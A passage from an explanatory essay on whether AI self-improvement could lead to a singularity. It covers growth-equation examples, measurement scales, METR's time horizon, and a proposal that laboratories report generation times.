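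Burtsev concludes that the transition depends on the structure of the research process and needn't happen at any particular level of intelligence. This doesn't count against the quality requirement, because Burtsev's model excludes the possibility that quality is essential. Burtsev measures ability by how cheaply a system can complete a set of tasks, which assumes that each task has a finite cost. The measure doesn't work if no amount of money would let a given AI system find the next important idea.

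### What the measurements can't settle

Ord shows that whether an explosion reaches a singularity depends on the returns at every later level of ability, so even perfect measurements of today's returns, or of any finite range, can neither confirm a singularity nor rule one out. Suppose that in the growth equation A starts at 1 and grows at 10 per cent a year, and p is 2. A reaches 8 in less than nine years, by which time it is growing at 80 per cent a year. If p then falls to 1, A keeps growing at 80 per cent a year and never becomes infinite. Now suppose A starts the same way but p is ½, so that growth slows to 3.5 per cent a year over 37 years. If p then rises to 2, A becomes infinite 28 years later.

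Returns could change like this for ordinary reasons. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" when AI is much better at improving some algorithms than others. Once AI has improved the algorithms it is good at improving, the others limit overall efficiency. A spurt that ended this way could look like the stall expected under the quality requirement. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to find out whether people or better models could improve the remaining algorithms.

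Whether progress seems to accelerate can also depend on the scale. Suppose a score goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in successive years, which is faster than exponential. Its logarithm to base 2 goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is exponential. Taking the logarithm again gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is a straight line. The prediction that progress will "keep accelerating" means little until someone specifies a scale. Efficiency is a good choice for testing the labour-and-speed view because a doubling has a clear meaning, namely that the same chips can do twice as much of the same work.

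Ord points out that whether a quantity reaches infinity depends much less on such choices, since the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit. But a narrow measure can reach infinity while broader ones don't. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test. The model might still be unable to keep learning on the job, learn from a few examples or have original ideas, and another system might handle much harder tasks with less computation. An infinite time horizon would therefore not be evidence of general quality superintelligence.

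Doubling times don't show how long each round of AI development takes, which matters for telling the two views apart. If one laboratory releases a model every six months that is twice as good as the last, and another releases one every year that is four times as good, ability doubles every six months at both. But only shrinking rounds could lead to a singularity. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, meaning the length of each round, especially for the main training run and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. If rounds got shorter while each brought the same gain, the acceleration would be coming from speed. If rounds stayed the same length and the gains grew, the cause could be either better researchers or more of them, and finding out which would require an experiment that held one of these fixed.
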